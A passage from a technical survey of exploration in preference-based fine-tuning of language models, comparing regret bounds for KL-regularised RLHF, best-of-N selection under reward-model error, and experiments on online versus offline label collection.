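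| Error in the reward difference | Largest loss, no penalty | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

With $\beta=0.01$, the penalty makes no difference to the guarantee until the error falls below 0.08.

Reward errors typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ labels, so squared errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Cumulative regret therefore grows more slowly when each round's loss is proportional to the squared error instead of the error. Over $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, losses of $1/\sqrt t$ add up to about 199, while losses of $1/t$ add up to about 9.8, which is roughly $\log T$.

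### Guarantees with and without a bonus

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, used a formula of this kind to analyse an algorithm with no bonus. The learner first labels responses from the reference policy and fits a reward model. It then labels responses from the best policy under that model, and fits the reward again to all the labels. To reach a KL-regularised gap of order $\epsilon$, the two stages need numbers of labels of order

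$$\frac{D^2e^B\log M}{\beta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^B\log M}{\beta\,\epsilon},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible reward and $M$ the number of reward models under consideration. $D^2$ measures how much two reward models can disagree about a single response, relative to their average disagreement about responses from the reference policy. It is large if the reference policy rarely gives the responses that would tell the models apart.

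Only the second stage gets longer as $\epsilon$ shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\epsilon$ doubles the length of that stage, whereas the earlier bounds required four times as many labels. The paper also proves that any algorithm, with or without a bonus, needs a number of labels at least of order $\log M$ times the smaller of $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ and $1/\epsilon^2$. The faster rate is therefore possible only when $\epsilon$ is below about $\beta$.

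Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage assumption by adding a bonus to the estimated reward. Their regret bound is of order

$$\frac{d_E\log(MT)}{\beta},$$

where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension. The bonus solves a specific problem in the proof. The loss formula measures errors under the intermediate policies $\pi_s$, which the learner has never used. If the bonus is large enough that the estimated reward is never below the true one, the loss is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error under the learner's own policy. The learner samples from that policy, so its data limit this error. However, the theorem assumes that the learner sees numerical rewards. The paper says that the result extends readily to comparisons, but doesn't give that proof.

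*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves logarithmic regret for comparisons without a bonus. In each round, the learner fits the reward to all the labels so far and computes the best policy under that fit. It then compares a response from this policy with one from the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\log(MT).$$

The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the models considered, and that the learner finds the best fit and the best policy exactly. Without optimism, the proof has to use the limits on probability ratios to relate the intermediate policies to the ones that generated the labels. This produces the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. The paper leaves open whether that factor is necessary.

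The paper proves a bound of the same form for preferences that no reward function explains. In this case, the learner aims for the Nash equilibrium of the KL-regularised game, in which a response's chance of beating the equilibrium policy replaces its reward. This chance is between 0 and 1, so the limits on the ratio hold without a separate assumption about rewards. However, the learner has to compute a new equilibrium in every round.

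The paper's simulations used six actions and $\beta=1$. Greedy sampling had slightly higher cumulative regret than the optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate. The simulations did not include weaker penalties (smaller $\beta$), where the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is much larger.

### What happens when the penalty is weak

A common choice in DPO is $\beta=0.1$, for which $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000. The greedy paper also has a theorem for comparisons collected in advance, and this one includes all its constants. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, after

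$$\frac{6\,e^{1+2/\beta}\log(M/\delta)}{\beta\,\epsilon}$$

labels. With a million reward models, $\epsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence, this is about 41,000 labels for $\beta=1$ and 27 trillion for $\beta=0.1$.

Training can also improve the policy only slightly when the penalty is strong. If the learner estimates a reward of zero for every response, $\hat\pi$ is the reference policy, and by the loss formula its gap is at most $1/(8\beta)$. For $\beta=1$, the reference policy is therefore within 0.125 of the best policy before anyone labels a pair. For $\beta=0.1$, its gap can be as large as 0.67.

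Assuming rewards between 0 and 1 also favours the greedy method. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means the better response wins only 73% of the time. If rewards range over 5 points, the limit on the ratio is $e^{5/\beta}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$ for $\beta=0.1$.

The actual ratio is often much smaller, because no probability can exceed 1. A response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can become at most 100 times as likely, whatever the penalty. Bonuses are therefore most useful when good responses are very rare. Zhao and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that starting models often cover good responses. Choosing the best of several samples can compete with PPO on open-ended conversation, and a starting model can solve most maths problems in several attempts.

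### The example in which online DPO fails

Xie and colleagues' counterexample has one prompt and two responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of ½. The reference policy gives A with probability $p=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, and the learner considers only the reference policy and the best policy.

Online DPO samples both responses from its current policy, which starts as the reference policy. As long as every pair consists of two copies of B, the labels contain no information and both policies have the same DPO loss. In the example, the learner resolves this tie by keeping the reference policy. A appears in a pair with probability at most $2p$, so the learner has a constant chance of never seeing A in the first $1/(2p)$ rounds.

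With $\beta=0.01$, the reference policy gives A with probability $p$ of about four in a million, while the best policy almost always gives it. The reference policy's gap is 0.375, and $1/(2p)$ is the earlier figure of 134,000 rounds. Xie and colleagues point out that DPO trained on data collected in advance fails on the same example.

XPO would switch to the best policy after one round, because its bonus breaks the tie.

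The failure takes many rounds only when the penalty is very weak, as the next table shows. The proof requires $\beta$ below about 0.087.

| $\beta$ | Limit on the ratio, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Rounds for which online DPO can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | Not covered |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | Not covered |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 6 |
| 0.02 | $5\times10^{21}$ | 259 |
| 0.01 | $3\times10^{43}$ | 134,000 |

### Whether the results contradict each other

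The example meets the assumptions of the greedy theorem, because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its two policies correspond to two reward models, one of which is correct. Greedy sampling takes its second response from the reference policy, and its current policy also starts as the reference policy, so it can fail in the same way. This does not contradict the theorem, because with $\beta=0.01$ the theorem's regret bound is far larger than any regret the learner could build up in 134,000 rounds.

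The example also partly answers the question the greedy paper leaves open. Any regret bound that holds however the learner breaks ties must grow exponentially with $1/\beta$, although the exponent could be smaller than in the current theorem.

The other positive results avoid the problem through their assumptions. In the example with $\beta=0.01$, the coverage coefficient $D^2$ is at least about 67,000, so the first stage of the two-stage method would need about 670 million labels, ignoring constants and the remaining factors. The 2025 method has no such requirement, but it uses an exploration bonus.

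These theorems don't settle whether a bonus is worthwhile when $\beta=0.1$. Suppose the reference policy gives the better of two responses once in 1,000 samples, and its reward is 1 higher. The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective gives that response 96% of the time, and the reference policy scores 0.31 lower on that objective. A passive learner would need an average of 500 pairs to see the better response. This is feasible for one prompt, but if 10,000 prompts each had an unrelated rare response like this, the learner would need about five million pairs.

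A bonus might not reduce the number of these labels by much. XPO succeeds immediately in Xie and colleagues' example because there is only one alternative to the reference policy. If there were 1,000 unseen responses with nothing in common, and any of them could be the good one, a learner that tried each in turn would also need about 500 rounds on average. The bonus is more useful when the reward model can rule out many unseen responses at once.

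In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described passive exploration as provably suboptimal when good responses are unlikely to appear by chance, citing Xie and colleagues' result. Zhang and colleagues' own theorem compares the learner with the best policy under the true reward, without a KL penalty, so the faster rates for KL-regularised objectives don't apply to it.

A learner could approximate that goal by using a small $\beta$. If the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time, the penalty for always giving it is $\beta\log100$, which is below 0.1 only if $\beta$ is below about 0.022. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is then about $10^{20}$, even though a passive learner would see the best response in about one pair out of 50.

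## Limits of choosing among the model's own samples

Practical selection rules choose only among responses sampled from a language model. If a better response isn't in the sample, neither Thompson sampling nor an exploration bonus can select it.

### How often a good response appears

If a model gives a response with probability $p$ per sample, the chance that it appears at least once among $N$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^N$.

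| Probability per sample | Appears among 16 | Appears among 100 | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | Almost always | 29 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 63% | 300 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1.0% | 30,000 |

A model rarely repeats a long response word for word, so $p$ is best read as the total probability of all responses that are good in the same way.

Larger sets of samples also bring diminishing returns. Suppose the true rewards of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 samples is then 2.5 above the mean on average, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. Even a perfect reward model could not beat these averages by choosing among samples.

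The limit is less severe when prompts have something in common. With 10,000 prompts and 16 candidates each, a kind of response with probability 0.001 would appear in about 160 of the candidate sets. If the selection rule picks some of these responses for labelling, the reward model can learn that such responses are good in general. But the final policy still has to produce them, and if it only chooses the best of 16 samples from the original model, it will have one available for about 1.6% of prompts.

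### Training the policy between rounds

Training the policy on the labels collected so far can make good responses more common in the next round, even if nobody has seen the best ones. Suppose the best answers to a question have three independent qualities, each present in 10% of samples, so all three occur together in 0.1%. Labels on ordinary samples are enough to show that each quality is desirable on its own. If training raises the frequency of each quality to 50%, 12.5% of samples will have all three, and a set of 16 will include at least one such response 88% of the time.

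Comparing the model's own samples doesn't help it find a good response whose parts are useless separately. For example, a proof might depend on an unusual construction that has no value until the argument is complete. Labels on ordinary attempts then don't favour the construction, and training on them can make it rarer. Suppose 10% of samples have an estimated reward 0.5 higher than the rest, and the unseen proof, which has a probability of 0.001, has the same estimated reward as the rest. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies the odds of the favoured samples by $e^5$, or about 148. The proof's probability falls to about 0.00006, so a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 47,000 samples instead of 3,000.

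Liu and colleagues found that generating responses with the latest policy, even without an exploration rule, improved label efficiency over training on a fixed dataset. This held for all three training losses and all three model sizes. The improvement doesn't show how often training uncovered previously rare responses, because fresh samples also help correct the current policy's common mistakes.

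### Coverage sets a minimum amount of sampling

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count the responses that the learner samples from a language model separately from the rewards that it requests. Their learner sees numerical rewards, but they also explain how to adapt the method to comparisons.

The cost of sampling depends on the coverage coefficient,

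$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best policy under the KL-regularised objective. If that policy nearly always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 samples, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 1,000. Unlike coverability, this coefficient depends on the reference policy itself.

Foster and colleagues consider policies that multiply the reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(\phi(x,y)^\top\theta/\beta)$ and then rescale them, where $\phi$ gives $d$ features and $\theta$ is a weight vector. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that in the worst case a learner must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

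$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C_{\text{cov}}\big\}.$$

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The reference policy nearly always gives a useless response. The hidden response's features equal the true weights, so a policy is likely to produce it only if its weights already point in nearly the same direction. The learner can try one direction after another, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$, or it can keep sampling from the reference policy until the hidden response appears. Once it does, the learner has almost nothing left to learn, so the problem needs very few labels but many samples.

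The bound holds even for a learner that can sample from every policy of this form, but it is modest for typical settings. With $\beta=0.1$, it is at most about 150 samples, ignoring constants. With 4,096 features, no value of $\beta$ raises it above about 3,000, because searching over directions eventually gets easier as $\beta$ shrinks. It grows much larger only with more features and a weak penalty. The theorem shows that good coverage can be necessary, but not that language models usually need it.

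### Drawing many samples and labelling few

SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, makes the number of labels independent of coverage. Its first phase collects a small set of varied comparisons, which they call a spanner:

1. Draw many pairs of responses to a prompt from the reference policy.
2. Calculate the width of each pair from its features and the pairs already labelled.
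3. Request feedback if the width exceeds a threshold $\nu$, then move on to the next prompt.

Most pairs require some computation but no label. In the earlier example with two features and $\lambda=1$, suppose every pair differs by one unit in either detail or formality, but not both. With $\nu=0.2$, the learner stops requesting labels for each feature after 24 comparisons that differ in it, so it requests at most 48 labels however many pairs it draws. Drawing more pairs only makes the learner more likely to find a rare kind of difference. The elliptical potential lemma gives a similar limit on labels for any number of features.

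In the second phase, the learner fits the reward to all the feedback so far and compares a response from an improved policy with one from the reference policy. To sample from the improved policy, it draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat\Delta/\beta)$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the response's estimated reward minus the opponent's. If the comparison's width exceeds $\nu$, the learner sets $\hat\Delta$ to zero. Without this step, a badly overestimated reward could make the policy concentrate on responses so rare that sampling them would take far more than $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts.

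For a KL-regularised gap of $\epsilon$, the numbers of reward requests and samples are at most of order

$$T_{\text{data}}=\frac{R_{\max}^2d^2}{\beta\min\{\epsilon,\beta\}},\qquad T_{\text{comp}}=C_{\text{cov}}\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\,T_{\text{data}}^2,$$

up to logarithms. Only the second bound includes coverage. With ten features, $R_{\max}=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the first is 20,000. If $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 1,000, the second is 40 trillion samples. Computer scientists call this efficient because it grows polynomially, but no developer could afford it. The final policy also uses rejection sampling, so each answer to a user would take about 1,000 samples.

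When the labels are comparisons instead of numerical rewards, the learner fits the Bradley–Terry model and needs $e^{R_{\max}}$ times as many labels. This factor is about 2.7 when rewards range over 1 point and 148 when they range over 5.

A developer can still use the central idea without the full algorithm by generating thousands of candidates, measuring their widths with a frozen embedding and paying for labels on only a few. Generating 3,000 candidates of 500 tokens each for one prompt takes 1.5 million tokens, which might be worthwhile if each label needs an expert's time.

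### What training alone can't guarantee

XPO and similar methods try to avoid this large search by training a policy that produces exploratory responses directly. Foster and colleagues prove that this can't always be done efficiently. If an algorithm requests feedback only on ordinary samples from policies of the form described above, it can't guarantee that the number of labels and the running time will both stay manageable. This holds even if the running time is allowed to grow polynomially with $e^{1/\beta}$, as it does in SpannerSampling's bound.

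The proof turns a hard logic problem into a prompt. Each response stands for one clause of a logical formula, and the policy's weights assign true or false to each variable. Unless the weights satisfy a large share of the clauses, the policy almost always gives an empty, uninformative response. Finding a useful exploratory policy is therefore as hard as solving the logic problem. The theorem assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard but unproven conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use random numbers.

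The theorem implies that no fast method can always find the lowest-loss policy that XPO's guarantee requires. It doesn't show that gradient training fails on natural language, where prompts are unlikely to encode hard logic problems. It also doesn't apply to rules such as double Thompson sampling, because choosing from 100 candidates produces a different distribution from any single policy in the class. The lower bound based on coverage still applies to those rules.

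### Exploring part of a response at a time

A long response can be rare even when each of its steps is fairly common. If it requires 20 particular choices and the reference policy makes each one half the time, the whole response appears about once in a million samples. A learner that can return to a partial response and sample different continuations has a 50% chance of making the right choice each time it samples a step.

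Foster and colleagues extend SpannerSampling with an algorithm that first learns how to finish partial responses, then works backwards to the beginning. The number of samples it needs depends on the largest probability ratio for a single token instead of a whole response, so it can be exponentially smaller. The algorithm can also work in steps longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof.

The guarantee needs the extra assumption that the best policy's probabilities at every token are given by a linear function of that step's features. This doesn't follow from having linear rewards. The other factors in the bound are also much worse than SpannerSampling's, and the researchers describe the result as a proof of concept. Both algorithms apply only to policies with fixed features. The researchers consider extending them to ordinary neural networks perhaps the most important open question.

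### Other ways to widen the candidate set

Raising the sampling temperature makes unusual choices more likely, but it affects every token. At temperature $\tau$, a token with original probability $p$ is sampled with probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. Suppose a good 200-token response needs one unusual choice with a probability of 1%, and each of its tokens also has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error. For simplicity, treat each as a choice between two options.

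| Temperature | Makes the unusual choice | Has no errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 82% | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

A small increase in temperature helps in this example, but a large one makes good responses rarer than before. The best temperature depends on how many tokens have harmless alternatives, so it will be different for a poem than for a calculation.

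Another model can supply responses that the policy rarely gives. This needs no search if the other model already answers well, but the policy still has to learn to produce similar text, and the KL penalty can outweigh the gain in reward from doing so. If the reference policy gives a kind of answer once in a million samples, the penalty for always giving that kind of answer is at least about 1.4 when $\beta=0.1$. Labels on such responses won't change the best policy much unless their advantage in reward is greater than this. Fine-tuning on the other model's responses first, and using the result as the new reference policy, would reduce the penalty. When comparisons are between models, the reward model may also learn to recognise the better model's style instead of what makes its answers better.

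A third approach selects candidates that are far apart in the language model's internal representation. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes its method, RepExp, as a simplified, practical version of a theoretical algorithm that explores at test time. Such methods use the same kind of width as SpannerSampling. If 2,999 of 3,000 candidates are near-copies and one takes a different approach, a random pair includes the unusual response only 0.07% of the time. A rule based on representations can select that response without labels if its embedding is different enough.

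Selection of this kind doesn't make the unusual response more likely to be sampled. It reduces the number of labels, but the developer must still generate all 3,000 samples. Novelty bonuses during training, such as the count-based ones described earlier, are meant to make the policy itself produce more varied text. Another such bonus uses random network distillation, which treats a response as new if a trained network can't predict a fixed random network's output for it. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* points out that these methods need extra networks, which makes them harder to use with large language models. These novelty measures can't distinguish an original answer from nonsense without a reward model or a labeller.

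### When more candidates make the choice worse

Reward models are least reliable on unusual text, so a larger set of samples also contains more responses with undeserved high scores. For example, a good kind of response might have a probability of 0.001, and the reward model might score it above everything except a useless kind whose probability is 0.0001. A large enough set will probably contain the useless kind, which will then get the highest score.

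| Candidates | Good response appears | Useless response appears | Reward model picks a good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 57% |
| 2,400 | 91% | 21% | 72% |
| 10,000 | Almost always | 63% | 37% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this trade-off is general. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, and let $C$ be the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from the policy $\pi^*$ that the learner wants to match. Once $N$ is large enough compared with $C$, the loss from choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ samples is at most of order

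$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon,$$

leaving out logarithms and the range of the rewards. The first term falls as good responses become easier to find, and the second rises as the reward model has more chances to be wrong. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two are equal at 100 candidates, where each is 0.1.

Rare responses also require a more accurate reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method of choosing among samples using a reward model with error $\varepsilon$ loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ in reward. If the policy to be matched always gives a response that the model samples with probability 0.001, $C$ is 1,000. An error of 0.01 can then lose the learner at least about 0.08, however many candidates it draws.

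Their alternative to taking the highest score is to choose a response at random, weighting each one in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A parameter separate from the number of samples sets how strongly the method favours high scores, so a few responses with inflated scores can't dominate the choice as more samples are drawn. The method's loss guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

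Huang and colleagues chose among up to 8,192 samples from the small language model Phi-3-Mini and measured the percentage improvement in accuracy over the model's ordinary responses.

| Test and reward model | Highest score | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K, ARMO (7 billion parameters) | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MATH, Llama-based (3 billion parameters) | +41.7% | +41.5% |

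With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of thousands of responses was worse than choosing one at random. With better reward models, choosing from the large set helped, and the cautious method made little difference. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because the researchers tuned its parameter but fixed the number of candidates for the other method. The tests have correct answers, so they show how errors in a learned reward model affect the choice, but not how people would judge the responses.

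A response that the reward model scores too highly does less harm during data collection than in a final policy. If the selection rule shows it to a labeller, the labeller will usually reject it, and the reward model can be corrected with that label. Caution is therefore more useful when choosing the final policy, while a learner collecting labels from paid labellers has reason to test responses whose high scores are uncertain.

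Small candidate sets may not reveal these mistakes before training exploits them. Suppose a useless response has a probability of one in a million and an estimated reward 1 higher than every other response. It would appear in about one of every 10,000 sets of 100 candidates. With $\beta=0.1$, training on the estimated reward would raise its probability to about 2%, and 29% of sets of 16 samples from the new policy would include it. Sampling from the latest policy between rounds therefore lets labellers catch errors that were too rare to find in the original model's responses.

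## Measured gains over passive preference collection

A learner can improve on passive collection by having labellers compare responses from the current model instead of an old one. It can also use its uncertainty to choose which of those responses they compare. Researchers often test both changes together, so a large reduction in labels doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty estimates helped.

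The words "offline" and "online" can also confuse readers because researchers define them differently. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) call training online if the policy learns from its own fresh samples, even when a learned model judges them. Asghari and colleagues call it online only if the labeller also compares fresh samples.

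| Method | Responses that the labeller compares | Responses that train the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training in Tang and colleagues | From an old model | The same labelled pairs |
| Online training in Tang and colleagues | From an old model | Fresh samples, judged by a learned model |
| Offline RLHF in Asghari and colleagues | From the starting model | Fresh samples, scored by a reward model |
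| Online RLHF in Asghari and colleagues | From the current policy | Fresh samples, scored by a reward model |
| Online RLHF with infomax | From the current policy, selected by uncertainty | Fresh samples, scored by a reward model |

The second and third rows describe much the same procedure, although one paper calls it online and the other offline.

### Fresh samples without new labels

Tang and colleagues compared the first two rows on four public preference datasets, which cover summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair and stood in for the true preferences. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to judge new samples as the policy trained. Both policies had 770 million parameters and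 used the IPO loss, which is related to DPO and aims for a fixed gap between the two responses' log probability ratios.

The online policy had a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, without any extra labels from the large model. The advantage was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain the advantage, because the researchers tried several settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy. They did not equalise computation between the two, and online training needs more.

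Policies were compared at equal KL divergence from the starting model because each method's win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from that model. At a single checkpoint, one method could look better merely because its policy had moved a more favourable distance.

The wider range of responses produced by online sampling did not account for most of the difference between online and offline training. The researchers saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The pairs reproduce the online run when used in their original order, but in random order they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the chatbot comparisons, where the result came close to the online one. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Higher-quality responses did not solve the problem either, since offline training improved only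 slightly on the starting model when both responses in each pair came from the fully trained online policy. It seems to matter most that each pair comes from a policy close to the one being trained.

Pairs collected by online exploration may therefore be less useful to a developer who later trains a different model directly on them. Fitting a reward model to the pairs and drawing fresh samples can help, but only to a point, because the learned preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data the preference model was trained on. New labels on newer responses can correct this.

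In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, too, fresh samples without new labels achieved about 85% of the improvement over offline DPO that new labels gave.

### The Gemma experiment

Asghari and colleagues measured what new labels add. They trained Gemma, a model with about nine billion parameters, on a pool of 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of people. The experiment had four arms:

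- **Offline.** The starting model supplies every pair, and training begins once all the labels are in.
- **Periodic.** The learner updates its models at intervals, so later pairs come from a newer policy.
- **Online.** The learner updates the reward model and the policy after each small batch of choices.
- **Online with infomax.** The learner also chooses each pair, using the ensemble of 100 heads described earlier.

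In the fourth arm, the learner samples 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy, and infomax selects the one of the 120 possible pairs on which the heads' predictions differ most.

This arm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000. At Gleave and Irving's assumed five minutes per comparison, 200,000 labels would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and 20,000 would take about ten months. The larger candidate sets needn't mean generating more responses in total. Sixteen responses for each of 20,000 labels come to 320,000, which is fewer than the 400,000 needed for two responses for each of 200,000 labels.

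The tenfold saving combines the effects of online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration. Asghari and colleagues plot a curve for each arm and conclude that each change brings enormous gains, but in discussing the results they give a figure only for the fourth arm's saving over the first. The two savings multiply, so if plain online training matched the offline result with 50,000 labels, for example, it would account for a factor of 4 and infomax for a factor of 2.5.

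Liu and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of the second factor, because its baseline already sampled from the latest policy. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many queries as that baseline. Part of the saving came from training the policy on pairs that the heads had labelled, and the models and task were different, so the figure can't be applied directly to Gemma.

Asghari and colleagues also show two answers to a maths question about a walker's speed, among examples they describe as simple and extreme. The offline model sets up the right equation but makes an algebra mistake, while the model trained with infomax gets the right answer. A single algebra mistake is weak evidence, since the offline model might avoid it in another sample.

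### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues had to overcome "tanking", their term for a drop in performance that they say is common during RLHF. They did this by adding a small positive amount, the affirmative nudge, to every training signal. They list the nudge among the features behind their gains, along with the uncertainty model and the selection rule, so exploration may not account for all of the improvement.

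The policy trains with a variant of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that samples a response and changes its log probability in proportion to a signal from the reward model. In theory, adding a constant to the signal makes no difference on average, because

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0.$$

The benefit must therefore come from differences between real training and this calculation, such as small batches and finite steps.

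One possible explanation is that the nudge stops probability from moving to responses that weren't sampled. Suppose two sampled responses have signals of +0.3 and −0.3, and an update lowers the first one's log probability by 1 and the second one's by 1.2. The sum of each signal times its change is $-0.3+0.36=0.06$, so the update counts as an improvement although both responses have become less likely. Their lost probability goes to other responses, which could be worse than either. A nudge of 0.05 raises the signals to +0.35 and −0.25, and the same update then scores −0.05, so training would discourage it.

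This explanation is conjecture, but Tang and colleagues observed a similar drift with IPO. During training, the winning responses in the original dataset became less likely under every policy, most clearly under the offline ones.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that their method with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. They base this on a curve with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, fitted separately to each method's win rate after $n$ labels:

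$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}.$$

Write $a_1,b_1$ for the exploration method and $a_0,b_0$ for offline training. Setting the two win rates equal shows that exploration with $n$ labels matches offline training with

$$m=a_0\Big(\frac n{a_1}\Big)^{b_1/b_0}$$

labels. The gain, $m/n$, therefore grows in proportion to $n^{b_1/b_0-1}$, and a small change in the ratio of exponents has a large effect. The next table starts from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels.

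| Ratio $b_1/b_0$ | Gain at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 2.2 | 1,100 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

A thousandfold gain therefore requires the exploration method's exponent to be about 2.2 times the offline exponent, and for that ratio to hold well beyond the measured range. The offline curve must be extrapolated from 200,000 labels to a billion, a factor of 5,000.

The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%. If offline training levelled off below the exploration method's win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, so the ratio would be meaningless. If exploration levelled off first, the gain would stop growing and then shrink. Win rates did level off in Dwaracherla and colleagues' 2024 experiment.

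Even without a ceiling, a ratio of labels can make a small difference in quality look large. If $b_0$ were 0.1, raising the offline win rate from 80% to 81% would take 67% more labels. Unless the developers added prompts to the original 200,000, a million labels would also mean five pairs per prompt, so later labels might improve the model less than early ones.

The measured tenfold gain doesn't depend on this extrapolation, but other groups will find the gain hard to check because the paper leaves out details needed to reproduce the work.

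### Why infomax returned

Infomax did much worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment, but the same group chose it in 2026. Asghari and colleagues say they chose it because a label on the pair it selects should be informative. They call the method information-directed exploration, but its rule has no term for reward, unlike the information-directed sampling that Qi and colleagues use. None of the four arms in the 2026 experiment used double Thompson sampling, so the experiment doesn't show that infomax is now better.

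The change in candidate responses may have helped. In 2024 they came from a fixed model, and infomax could keep using labels on poor responses with uncertain rewards. In 2026 they came from a policy in training, which should produce fewer poor responses as it improves. The candidate sets were also smaller, so each was less likely to include a rare and strange response.

The reward model also needed to be accurate over a wider range of responses in 2026, because it supplied training signals for whatever the policy produced, good or bad. In 2024 it only had to pick the best of 100 responses, so mistakes about mediocre ones hardly mattered.

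No experiment tests these explanations directly, but two results are consistent with the second. When Liu and colleagues compared selection rules, choosing the most uncertain pair gave a better final policy than choosing both responses by Thompson sampling, though pairing one Thompson draw with an uncertain opponent was better still. Melikidze and colleagues tested reward models trained on the pairs that each rule had selected. On RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, infomax raised the base model's score by 0.297, while double Thompson sampling raised it by 0.224. The researchers treat differences of 0.02 or more as significant.

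### Active selection against random pairs

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that its selection rule made DPO learn faster and reach better final performance. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a similar rule in online DPO, where both the selected and the random pairs come from the current policy. The random baseline therefore also benefits from fresh samples, and any gain over it would be due to selection.

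The experiments used four models with up to seven billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from UltraFeedback, and the judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and the strong reward model Skywork as the judge, models trained with either method won about 50% to 60% of comparisons with the starting model, and the difference between the methods was not significant. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random selection. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

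This is evidence against one selection rule, but it does not test infomax. The rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward difference. The second step favours pairs that the model already ranks confidently, and it has no ensemble to separate missing knowledge from label noise. Implicit rewards may also be a poor basis for selection. Tang and colleagues found that policies used as classifiers predicted preferences less accurately than separate preference models of the same size. A win rate close to 50% also means that training has barely improved the policy, which leaves little room for any selection rule to do better than the others.

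Active selection did help in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge, random selection lowered average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 12.4 points (standard deviation 14.1), while active selection lowered it by 0.4 points (standard deviation 0.8). Some, but not all, of the random runs had collapsed. The two methods differed much less on the stronger models.

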